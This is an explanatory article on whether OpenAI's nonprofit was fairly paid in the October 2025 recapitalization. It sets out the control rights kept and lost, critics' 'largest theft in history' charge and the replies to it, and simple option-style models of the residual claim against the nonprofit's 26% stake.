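# Was OpenAI's nonprofit fairly compensated? The "largest theft in history" charge

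## What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a business controlled by a charity. Its founders set up the charity, OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit"), in 2015 as a research laboratory. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary ("the company") to raise money it could not get from donors. The company capped returns to investors and staff, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. On October 28, 2025, the nonprofit exchanged that claim for about 26% of the company's ordinary shares, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises enough. It kept the power to choose the company's directors. OpenAI calls the exchange a recapitalization and counts the nonprofit among the best-funded charities ever. Critics think the nonprofit received far less than it gave up, and some have called the deal possibly the largest theft in human history.

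Much of that argument depends on what the nonprofit owned before the exchange, so the documents from 2015 and 2019 matter as much as the later ones.

### From charity to capped-profit company

The nonprofit is a Delaware non-stock corporation, which means it has no shareholders who could collect dividends or sell a stake. Its founders filed its certificate on December 8, 2015, according to registration papers from OpenAI (2017). Its stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not "the private gain of any person", according to the certificate as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donors gave the nonprofit $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024), and large cloud providers gave it computing credits.

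A charity like this has no owner to object to a bad price, so the state attorney general has that job. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought that building AGI would take something like $10 billion, which no donor was offering. Their answer, which OpenAI (2019) announced that March, was a partnership named OpenAI LP with a "capped-profit" design. Money was to leave the company in a set order. The company did not have to pay out anything: it could put all of its cash into research, and investors signed papers accepting this. If it did pay, investors and employees came first, each up to a cap that they had negotiated. The first investors' cap was 100 times their investment,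 so that someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Whatever remained went to the nonprofit. This is the residual claim. (The announcement gave no order of payment among the investors themselves.)

Later investors had different caps. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, was not part of the first round, Fortune (2019) reported. By 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the first investors' cap rise over time. Each new capped investor, and each increase in an existing cap, raised the amount that could be paid out ahead of the nonprofit's residual claim. But OpenAI expected the remainder to be very large. It wrote in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value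 than we'd owe" to investors and staff.

The nonprofit also held a small capped stake of its own. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, the nonprofit moved "certain assets" into the company in 2019 and took the stake in return, at a price based on an independent valuation. Reuters put that stake at about 2% in 2023, a figure that appears in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). (Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the restructuring, run by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates.)

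### Three assets and the fair-value rule

Besides that small stake, the nonprofit held three things of value before the recapitalization: control, the residual claim, and rights over OpenAI's intellectual property.

The nonprofit had unusually strong control over the company. It was the general partner, the partner that runs a partnership, so its board managed the company directly. All investors and employees agreed that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their own financial stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts.

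The residual claim had no upper limit, but it could have ended up worthless. If the company never earned enough to reach the caps, or chose to reinvest forever, the nonprofit would have collected only on its small capped stake.

The nonprofit's intellectual property is harder to determine. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers described the nonprofit's charitable assets as principally its capped and residual stakes, which suggests that most of the code and models belonged to the company by then. The nonprofit still had a reserved right over the end product, AGI. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. So the nonprofit could, at least on paper, have kept AGI off the market.

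American law lets a charity sell or exchange such assets, but it must receive fair market value, the price an informed, independent buyer and seller would agree on. If it receives less, the difference is a gift from the public to private people. One case that OpenAI's lawyers and their opponents disputed, *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), concerned a California nonprofit that had allegedly given charitable property to its own members for nothing. OpenAI's lawyers answered that their case was nothing like *Lynch*, because OpenAI's nonprofit had received fair value in 2019 and would exchange its interests for "a substantial equity stake" in the new company.

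The rule is hard to apply here because nobody traded residual claims on OpenAI, or the right to govern AGI, so there was no market price for either. There is also disagreement about what needed a price. OpenAI argued that the recapitalization was neither a sale nor a conversion because the nonprofit would stay in control, so a valuation that assumed a change of control was irrelevant. If that is correct, the nonprofit was owed a price for the residual claim and not much else, but if it also gave up part of its control, it was owed something for that too.

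### Three plans in ten months

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published a plan under which the nonprofit would have lost control. The company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire a staff and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said the change was needed because investors wanted conventional shares at the scale of funding it now required. It was also under some time pressure because $6.6 billion of recent funding would turn into debt without a restructuring, as The Fletcher School notes.

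The nonprofit was to receive shares in exchange for its interests, at a "fair valuation" determined by independent advisers. OpenAI gave no percentage. Press reports put the minority stake at 25% or more, while Not For Private Gain calculated a much lower range from a January 2025 report that the stake was worth about $30 billion. That is 19% of the company's last valuation of $157 billion, and about 9% of the $340 billion valuation then under discussion. These estimates conflict, most likely because the parties had not settled the number.

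On May 5, 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI (2025) announced a second plan, under which the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC and also become a large shareholder in it. The plan would still remove the profit caps. Altman wrote to employees that the caps had made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did in a world with many. Ten days later, the lawyers' letter to California said that the nonprofit would have the power to appoint directors, to remove them at any time for any reason, and to approve or refuse a change of mission or a sale of the company. The May plan did not settle how far the mission would bind those directors. Not For Private Gain objected that directors of a PBC do not have to put the mission first unless its certificate of incorporation requires it, whereas the old company's operating agreement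 did require it. In September, the chair of the board added in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion.

The final terms took effect on October 28, 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the split:

| Holder | Share of the company | Value at closing |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | 26%, plus a warrant | about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% | about $135 billion |
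| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | about $235 billion |

The nonprofit's figures imply that the whole company is worth $500 billion, and the last line follows from that value. Microsoft's figure comes from Fortune (2025).

Ordinary shares pay out very differently from a residual claim. Suppose, leaving aside the warrant and the old 2% stake, that the caps of all investors and staff added up to 100 units of money. If the company paid out 50 units over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules and 13 under the new ones. At 135 units the two arrangements come out level, at about 35 each. At 1,000 units the old claim would have brought in 900 and the shares bring in 260. So the exchange made the nonprofit richer in every future where OpenAI does moderately well, and poorer in the futures where it does what its founders said they were aiming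 for. (New share issues will also shrink the 26% over time, though new capped investors would have eaten into the residual claim as well.)

The warrant gives some of that upper range back to the nonprofit by entitling it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that mark, the more shares the nonprofit gets. Tenfold growth from $500 billion would mean a company worth $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares in the meantime, because the test is the price per share. OpenAI says the price is measured when the warrant expires, so an earlier peak might not count. Not For Private Gain read the condition more loosely, as a tenfold rise at any point within the 15 years.

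OpenAI has promised "significant additional equity" but has not published the number of shares, so outsiders would find the warrant very hard to value. However, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that a tax filing valued the nonprofit's rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. Not For Private Gain also worried that rewarding fast growth would tempt the nonprofit to favor speed where the public might need caution.

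OpenAI reports that independent financial advisers counseled the nonprofit's board, and Delaware's attorney general retained the investment bank Moelis to analyze the transaction. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed the price, but that claim is too strong as it stands.

### Which control rights survived

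The nonprofit still controls the company, but in a narrower sense than before.

| | 2019 structure | Since October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Management | The nonprofit's board ran the company | The company has its own board |
| Choice of directors | No separate board to choose | The nonprofit alone appoints; it can also remove |
| Priority of the mission | Over profit, in every decision | Over profit on safety and security; elsewhere directors balance it with other interests |
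| Releases of AI models | Under the nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt them |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit; outside Microsoft's license | No separate right; Microsoft has access through 2032, AGI included |

The nonprofit's power over directors comes from Class N stock, which only it holds. Under OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), the company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. Class N is separate from the nonprofit's 26% stake. The nonprofit could sell every ordinary share it owns and still appoint the board, as Aguilar and Bracy point out, and it loses that power only if its own board decides to give up the Class N stock. This helps OpenAI's case on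 price because the nonprofit did not trade its appointment power for the shares.

The nonprofit's power to remove directors is weaker than its power to appoint them. Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate of incorporation that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Based on October 2025 holdings, and if every ordinary share counts equally, shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the other shares, including Microsoft's, to do this over the nonprofit's opposition. The threat is remote for now, but it grows as the nonprofit's percentage falls.

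The nonprofit's surviving rights are stronger on safety. When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including stopping a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this somewhat encouraging but notes that OpenAI has never published what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so it is unclear which decisions the committee can veto.

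The nonprofit received a right of use in exchange for its rights in intellectual property. The company must give it reasonable access to research, models and staff free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. This access is useful to a charity that wants to run programs with AI, but it doesn't give the nonprofit the power to withhold AGI from sale.

The practical value of the nonprofit's powers depends on whether its directors would ever use them against the company. At the closing, all of those directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and as of September 2026 it had not named one.

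## Who called it theft, and in what words

Critics began calling OpenAI's restructuring theft in September 2024, three months before the company published a plan and more than a year before outsiders knew what the nonprofit would receive. Some said it would be theft only under certain conditions, while others thought the nonprofit might be cheated but refused to call it theft.

### Versions from before the deal

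In late September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a for-profit benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake, and Altman would receive shares for the first time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, asked the US tax agency, the IRS, to appoint an impartial board and "avert this theft of 501c3 resources". (Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts charities from tax.) The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the appeal in *AI 83 The Mask Comes Off* (2024). He himself wrote that if the directors allowed the change, it would be "a blatant breach of the fiduciary duties of the board", meaning their duties to serve the charity and its purpose.

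Days later, Sigal Samuel wrote in the Vox article "OpenAI as we knew it is dead" that the change felt like theft. In the same article, Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, said that lifting investors' profit caps would be a "money grab" unless the nonprofit was compensated. The nonprofit eventually received a 26% stake and a warrant, so by Hilton's standard the dispute is about whether that was enough.

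*The OpenAI Pastiche Edition*, published the same week, accused AI safety advocates of cynically exploiting the news, since OpenAI's rival Anthropic is also a PBC. That is a good answer to objections to PBCs as such, but not to the complaint about the nonprofit, because Anthropic never had a parent charity that was owed its profits.

In October 2024 the argument turned to price, after The Information reported that the nonprofit would get at least a quarter of the company. Mowshowitz argued in a post called "The Mask Comes Off: At What Price?" that OpenAI's value lay mostly in the small chance of an enormous success. The nonprofit would be selling that chance, and he thought it "shouldn't sell it cheap". In his view a fair deal would leave the nonprofit with a majority of the shares.

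Kelsey Piper quoted that post in another Vox article, *Inside OpenAI’s multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company* (2024). Many of the experts she interviewed thought a quarter was much too low, but she was "not inclined to grant" Musk "that much" when it came to his allegation of a massive theft of resources meant for the common good. She had covered OpenAI for six years and thought its leaders had sincerely believed in the nonprofit, and later in the capped-profit design. She thought their mistake was failing to foresee how hard employees and investors would push once they had billions at stake. She also doubted that the nonprofit's control was worth much, because the board had fired Altman in November 2023 and then had to take him back. She thought a rich foundation might do more for the mission than a nonprofit with "power on paper and none in practice".

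Piper said she would change her mind if the nonprofit were "massively undervalued" and sent away with a quarter of the company when careful estimates gave it most of the value. People could then call it a bait and switch. The nonprofit's share came out at 26%. However, she was writing about a plan under which the nonprofit would also lose control, and the nonprofit ultimately kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

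The grandest version of the charge has no known author. In late 2024 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, interviewed Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school. The producers advertised the episode with a line from an unnamed critic, who had called the restructuring "the theft of at least the millennium and quite possibly all of human history". Musk agreed with a shortened form of it, according to Gizbot's *Elon Musk Agrees to OpenAI Critic*, which also has the critic speaking on the podcast. That last detail is wrong. Only Chan Loui and the host, Rob Wiblin, speak in the interview, and neither uses the phrase. (Chan Loui actually ended on a hopeful note: the nonprofit might have far more money than most groups that try to protect humanity from AI.)

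When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all, Mowshowitz still expected the nonprofit to be underpaid. He wrote in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025) that he was "very worried they will still get massively stolen from", since most of the present value of OpenAI's future profits belonged to the nonprofit.

### The October 2025 headline and the replies

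Within days of the closing, Mowshowitz published *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025). He wrote "potentially" because the break-up of the Soviet Union arguably involved a larger theft, but he was confident that OpenAI's recapitalization was in the top two. He argued that it had moved hundreds of billions of dollars in value from the nonprofit to investors, though he left the full calculation to others.

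Many news reports had called the deal a win for the nonprofit. Mowshowitz agreed that it was a win compared with the December 2024 plan, but thought this was the wrong comparison. He wrote that it was like talking a mugger down from taking all your money to taking half, then calling the exchange a recapitalization.

Mowshowitz also suspected that Microsoft had picked up extra shares at the nonprofit's expense, but the figures he used are not evidence of this. OpenAI gave Microsoft's earlier stake as 32.5% and its new one as about 27%. Mowshowitz calculated that giving the nonprofit 26% should have cut Microsoft's stake to 24%. But the 32.5% left out the effect of recent funding rounds, and OpenAI did not present it as Microsoft's stake before the nonprofit received its shares.

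Mowshowitz quotes a statement by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group. The group said that OpenAI's nonprofit might be among the worst-performing charities ever in financial terms, because it had "voluntarily transferred" to private investors more of what the public was owed than perhaps any other charity had. The quoted passages never use the word "theft", and "voluntarily" suggests the transfer wasn't theft. The group also described the nonprofit as "already entitled" to most of the company's cash flows, which overstates a residual claim that paid nothing until the caps were met.

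People at OpenAI answered by pointing to how much the nonprofit now had. Altman said that it could become the best-resourced nonprofit in the world if OpenAI did well. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, joked that the company now had the "same greedy corporate structure" as Patagonia, Anthropic, Coursera and Change.org. When someone objected that the worry was the nonprofit's low share, McLaughlin replied that the nonprofit was worth only slightly less than all of Anthropic.

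Mowshowitz accepted that the nonprofit was still very rich, but thought that leaving the victim with a lot does not make it right to take the rest. He also went through McLaughlin's examples. At Patagonia, a nonprofit holds 98% of the shares and all the profits go to charitable causes. A nonprofit owns all of Change.org. These two examples support the critics' case better than OpenAI's, since charity gets everything in both. Coursera is an ordinary benefit corporation, and Mowshowitz allowed that Anthropic, which has a trust with a role in its governance, might be a closer match.

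Altman had made a different defense in May 2025. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes him telling employees that the restructuring was "not a sale, but a change of structure". That would mean the nonprofit had sold nothing, so it could not have been underpaid. But the nonprofit gave up its residual claim and investors' returns were no longer capped, so something valuable was transferred even if the restructuring isn't called a sale.

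OpenAI's best argument was that it needed the money. Its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual governance. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* contrasts this with an earlier Bloomberg report that investors had wanted more of the October 2024 round than OpenAI was selling. Mowshowitz accepted that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but he saw no reason to remove the caps on money OpenAI had already raised. He said doing so gave past investors hundreds of billions "in exchange for nothing". He also did not believe that investors would demand refunds if the restructuring failed, because they had bought in at a valuation of under $200 billion and the company was now worth $500 billion.

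This is a strong reply on the old caps, but "nothing" goes too far. By Mowshowitz's own account, Microsoft gave up several ways of blocking OpenAI, including possible objections to the conversion and a right of first refusal to supply its computing power. Microsoft also got things in return, such as OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the lifted cap Microsoft's concessions made up for, and any benefit from them went to the company and only indirectly to the nonprofit.

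### Price, control and promises

Mowshowitz and the Midas Project objected mainly to the price, and a larger stake for the nonprofit would have largely satisfied them. Mowshowitz was "reasonably happy" with what the attorneys general had obtained on control. He wrote that if the new control rights lasted and the nonprofit used them wisely, they would matter more than its share of the profits.

Responding to the December 2024 plan, the "Not for Private Gain" letter of April 2025 argued that the nonprofit should not surrender control at any price. Its signers included former OpenAI employees. Fortune covered the letter under a headline about a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission.

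Chan Loui had explained this view in the 80,000 Hours interview. She argued that, unlike most foundations, which matter because of the money they give away, OpenAI's nonprofit mattered because it sat inside a company trying to build AGI and could direct the work. She did not think any sum could replace that position. Wiblin added that foundations in this field struggle to spend more than a few billion dollars well, so even hundreds of billions in grants might buy less influence than control did. Chan Loui also acknowledged that if investors refused to put in more money while the nonprofit was in charge, the company might fall behind its competitors, and the nonprofit would then control a laboratory that no longer mattered.

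The revised plan of May 2025 answered much of this objection, and Mowshowitz thought the letter was plausibly a major cause of the talks between the attorneys general and OpenAI. Doubt remains about whether the nonprofit's control is real. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The two release delays that Kolter later described in court are weak evidence against his claim.

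Musk's complaint is about what he was promised as a donor. His lawsuit alleges that Altman and others drained the charity of technology and staff to enrich themselves. OpenAI calls the suit harassment by a competitor. Wiblin extended the point beyond donors, arguing that many scientists joined because OpenAI was a nonprofit and might otherwise have worked elsewhere, and that governments probably trusted it more for the same reason. Giving the nonprofit more shares would do little for any of them, because they were promised a laboratory that did not work for profit, not a well-funded foundation.

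### Whether "theft" is the right word

A thief takes property without the owner's consent. Mowshowitz's claim that OpenAI changed its structure "without permission" is hard to defend, because by his own account the board approved the recapitalization unanimously, and two attorneys general let it go ahead. But directors hold a charity's property for the public, and they wrong the public if they let it go for too little, even when they all vote in favor. That would be closer to a trustee selling the family house to a friend at half its value than to theft.

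In legal terms, directors who fail to act for the charity breach their fiduciary duty, and a deal that uses charitable assets to enrich insiders or investors confers a private benefit. *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* points out that it is neither unusual nor illegal for nonprofits to own for-profit companies. Selling one is also legal if the price is fair. Piper's example of a crime is a charity that sells land to a director's nephew for far less than it is worth.

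So the accusation depends on the price and, if there is no market price, on whether the people who set it were independent. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit should have its own lawyers and preferably its own valuation experts, and that Altman should stay out of the board's deliberations and vote. Employees with equity had the same conflict of interest, since any money the nonprofit failed to get went to them and the other shareholders.

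She did not expect a court to undo a restructuring. She thought the directors' position was difficult enough that a breach of duty would not be clear-cut. If a judge found the price unfair, the likely remedy was a new valuation and an order to pay the nonprofit more. A critic could therefore win in court without anyone calling the deal theft. The lack of a prosecution also doesn't show that the price was fair. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, warned Piper that with sums like $150 billion "the law has a way of getting weak".

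The words "in human history" are harder to defend than "theft". Mowshowitz gives no figure for the Soviet case, where insiders acquired oil fields and factories that already existed, while OpenAI's nonprofit lost a claim on profits that the company may never make. One can reasonably put a present value on that claim, as investors do with any share, but the ranking then depends on how likely one thinks an enormous success is. If OpenAI does only moderately well, the nonprofit will have gained from the exchange. The ranking also leaves out conquest and slavery, which Mowshowitz perhaps had in mind when he warned against stretching the definition.

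Mowshowitz also makes a narrower claim that doesn't depend on the word "theft", which is that no charity has ever transferred more value to private interests. This is much easier to believe. Chan Loui put the endowment of the Gates Foundation, which she considered the largest in the United States, at about $50 billion in 2024. If OpenAI's nonprofit was underpaid by more than that, its loss was larger than the entire endowment of any other American foundation.

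## Calculations of what the nonprofit was owed

Nobody traded the nonprofit's residual claim, so every figure for its value is an estimate, and the estimates differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the disagreement is about how much capped investors and staff could have collected in total, and how likely OpenAI was to earn far more than that.

### Estimates at the $157 billion valuation

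In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. Press reports put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $37.5 billion, roughly a quarter of the company, without explaining the figure. Some experts who spoke to Piper speculated that the figure covered only easily measured assets, such as intellectual property and business agreements. If so, it left out control and the residual claim.

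Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that even valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. The biggest clue was a tax filing in which OpenAI reported having no "controlled entities". Chan Loui thought this probably meant that the nonprofit had a right to no more than half of the company's future profits. If only profit rights counted, the nonprofit could be owed at most $78.5 billion, half of $157 billion.

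But a residual claim isn't a fixed percentage of profits, so an answer on a tax form reveals little about its value.

Mowshowitz thought most of OpenAI's value lay in the small chance of an enormous success, and wanted the nonprofit to end up with a majority of the shares. Piper valued that majority at $80 billion or more, which made Mowshowitz's minimum about the same as Chan Loui's maximum.

The investors' position gives Mowshowitz some support, because they were paying for a future very different from OpenAI's present. Cory Weinberg of The Information, quoted in the blog post *OpenAI’s $6.6B raise* (2024), estimated that people who invested at a $157 billion valuation probably needed OpenAI to be worth about $1 trillion to get a strong return. The seven companies that were already that large had a median free cash flow of $57 billion a year, while OpenAI was losing money.

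### The price of control

A buyer who wants to run a company usually pays more per share than one who only wants the income. This control premium is commonly 20% to 40%, and Piper used the top of that range.

Applying that percentage to the nonprofit's $37.5 billion stake would add $7.5 billion to $15 billion, while applying it to the whole company would add $31 billion to $63 billion. The whole company is the better base because the nonprofit could direct all of it, regardless of the size of its financial stake, and giving up that power might make everyone's shares more valuable. Using the stake makes sense in an ordinary takeover, where the buyer gets control by buying the shares that carry it.

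However, the $157 billion valuation was already based on the assumption that OpenAI would leave the nonprofit's control, so adding a premium to it counts the same value twice. If the valuation includes a premium of 20% to 40%, that premium is worth $26 billion to $45 billion.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the nonprofit had to be paid for control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of the investment firm Hangar Management, told Transformer that the law did not require a separate payment on top of the nonprofit's share of the valuation. Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the nonprofit had to be paid for everything of value it lost, including control and the company's dedication to charitable purposes. Their view fits the fair-value rule better, because an independent seller would not give away control that investors valued. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on fundraising,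 said that removing the charity's control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors.

The final deal made this dispute less important because the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, but it gave up direct management and the mission's priority on matters other than safety and security. A control premium of 20% to 40% on a $500 billion company would be $100 billion to $200 billion. That is the price of full control, and the nonprofit was owed only part of it. There seems to be no published estimate of how much.

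### A simple model of the two claims

The residual claim is easier to model. Let V be the total profits the company will ever pay out, and K the sum of all the caps. Under the old rules, the nonprofit received max(0, V − K), which is whatever was left after the caps, or nothing if profits never reached them. Under the new rules, it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V = K/0.74.

Mowshowitz reports that Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg, estimated the caps at about $272 billion in total. If that is right, the nonprofit's old claim pays more than its new stake whenever profits exceed $368 billion. If profits equal $500 billion, the company's value at the closing, the old claim pays $228 billion and the new stake pays $130 billion, a loss of $98 billion for the nonprofit. The other shareholders now hold shares worth $370 billion, replacing claims capped at $272 billion.

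Chan Loui's reading of the caps leads to the opposite result. She told 80,000 Hours that Microsoft's cap was 100 times its investment, or $1 trillion on $10 billion. If K is $1 trillion, the old claim is better only when profits exceed $1.35 trillion. If profits are $500 billion, the old claim pays nothing, and the nonprofit gains $130 billion from the exchange.

These sums treat $500 billion as certain, but it is an average over very different outcomes. Suppose OpenAI has a 75% chance of paying out $200 billion and a 25% chance of paying out $1.4 trillion. The average is still $500 billion, and the shares are still worth $130 billion. But with Levine's caps, the old claim is worth $282 billion, because it has a 25% chance of paying $1,128 billion. With caps of $1 trillion, it is worth $100 billion.

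The old claim gains from uncertainty because it works like a call option, a contract that pays only above a set level. Once profits are below the caps, a worse result costs the nonprofit nothing more, while every extra dollar above the caps belongs to it. A longer shot makes the effect stronger:

| Possible payouts, averaging $500 billion | Old claim if caps total $272 billion | Old claim if caps total $1 trillion | New 26% stake |
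|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion for certain | $228 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| 75% chance of $200 billion, 25% chance of $1.4 trillion | $282 billion | $100 billion | $130 billion |
| 90% chance of $100 billion, 10% chance of $4.1 trillion | $383 billion | $310 billion | $130 billion |

If the caps totaled $272 billion, the nonprofit lost by the exchange whatever the odds of each outcome. If they totaled $1 trillion, it lost only if much of OpenAI's value came from the chance of an enormous success. Mowshowitz thinks it did, with profits above the first $1 trillion making up most of OpenAI's expected profits. That is true of the example with a one-in-ten chance of $4.1 trillion, but not of the other two.

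### How high the caps were

Chan Loui's $1 trillion figure is probably too high for Microsoft, which was not among the first-round investors with the 100-times cap. If Microsoft's cap was the single-digit multiple that Altman mentioned in 2021, it would have been limited to less than $100 billion on its $10 billion investment. But the contracts are not public, and Chan Loui stated the 100-times figure as fact.

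Levine's total is probably too low. Mowshowitz thought it was low even when Levine calculated it, even though lower caps would strengthen his case. He said that one also had to account for the equity OpenAI had raised since then.

Some of that newer money may have had no cap. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, wrote that "until recently, every investor's cash flows were capped", which implies that some were not by May 2025. In late 2024 Chan Loui had said only that new investors were seeking to remove the caps, at least for themselves. Uncapped investors would have shared in the profits above the caps, which would have reduced the nonprofit's old claim. Nobody outside the company knows what fraction they were entitled to, but if it were a tenth of every dollar paid out, the nonprofit's claim on a guaranteed payout of $500 billion would fall from $228 billion to $178 billion,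 and its loss from $98 billion to $48 billion.

A bigger question is whether the caps rose every year. The rule change reported in 2023 would have raised the first investors' cap by 20% a year from 2025, though *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. Annual increases matter because any large profits are years away. Suppose OpenAI pays out everything in one sum after ten years, and investors discount future money by 10% a year. To be worth $500 billion today, that sum must be about $1.3 trillion. Fixed caps of $272 billion would leave the nonprofit with about $1 trillion, worth $395 billion today. But caps that grew by 20% a year would reach $1.7 trillion by then, so the nonprofit would get nothing.

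The exchange either cost the nonprofit $265 billion or gained it $130 billion, depending on the rule for increasing investors' profit caps. The true figure is probably in between, since the reports tied the increase to the 100-times cap and not to later investors' caps. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the caps.

### Other things the model leaves out

The model also does not account for the order of payment. Microsoft was entitled to 75% of profits until it recouped its investment and 49% after that, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler. If everyone else had reached their caps while Microsoft was still collecting its 49%, the nonprofit might have started receiving money before total profits reached K. In that case, the model slightly undervalues the old claim. The model also omits the nonprofit's own small capped stake.

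Other omitted factors favor the new shares. The nonprofit can sell the shares or borrow against them, while its earlier residual claim paid only if the company chose to distribute its profits.

The nonprofit also has a warrant, which its tax filing valued at $26.8 billion, in addition to its 26% stake, which was worth $140.2 billion by the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Adding the warrant to the stake's value at closing brings the nonprofit's package to about $157 billion. Using Levine's caps and treating a $500 billion payout as certain, this reduces the loss from $98 billion to about $71 billion.

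### Mowshowitz's estimate of the loss

Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion, and thought one could plausibly argue for over $500 billion, even if the new control rights were as strong as the old ones.

The $500 billion valuation covered the whole company, including the nonprofit's share. OpenAI described Microsoft's $135 billion stake as about 27% of the company "inclusive of all owners", and named the nonprofit among those owners. Mowshowitz originally believed that the valuation excluded the nonprofit's share, which would have made the whole company worth about $676 billion, but he later corrected this and apologized.

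The nonprofit's shares were worth $130 billion, so a loss of $250 billion means that its old claim was worth $380 billion, or 76% of the company. The claims of all the capped investors and staff would then have been worth only $120 billion. The model gives a loss of $253 billion with Levine's caps and a one-in-ten chance of $4.1 trillion, and about the same loss with fixed caps and a ten-year wait. But both cases use a cap total that Mowshowitz considers too low, and neither counts the warrant. His $250 billion is a defensible high estimate, though he presents it as a minimum.

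A loss of over $500 billion is impossible at the closing valuation. Even if the nonprofit had been entitled to all of a $500 billion company, it would have lost only $370 billion. Mowshowitz was also thinking of reports that OpenAI might go public at $1 trillion. At that value, the nonprofit's old claim would be worth $728 billion under Levine's caps and its shares $260 billion. The loss would be $468 billion, and a little uncertainty would push it past $500 billion. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reported a value of $852 billion for a planned listing, at which the loss would be about $358 billion, ignoring dilution. However, the fair-value rule concerns what the claim was worth when the nonprofit exchanged it, so a later price is relevant only as evidence of what informed buyers could have expected in October 2025.

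Mowshowitz quotes a passage by the journalist Garrison Lovely that gives much larger numbers. The economist Anton Korinek estimated that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion to the world. Using Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, Lovely calculated that the company would be worth $30.9 trillion. At that value, the nonprofit's old claim would be worth about $30 trillion, whichever total is used for the caps, and 26% of the shares would be worth $8 trillion.

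Mowshowitz calls the calculation "deeply silly" as a basis for valuing the company, partly because extra profits are worth less and less at that scale. It is useful only as one scenario among many. If investors valued the company at $500 billion, they can have given this outcome at most about a 1.6% chance, before any discount for the wait. But even a 1% chance would add $309 billion to the company's expected value, more than half of the valuation. A small disagreement about the probability of an extreme outcome can therefore affect the fair price more than OpenAI's likely earnings over the next few years.

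### The company's value under the old structure

All of these calculations apply the old rules to a company valued under the new ones. OpenAI's defenders can object that the company was worth less than $500 billion under the old rules, perhaps much less, so the nonprofit gave up a large share of a less valuable company.

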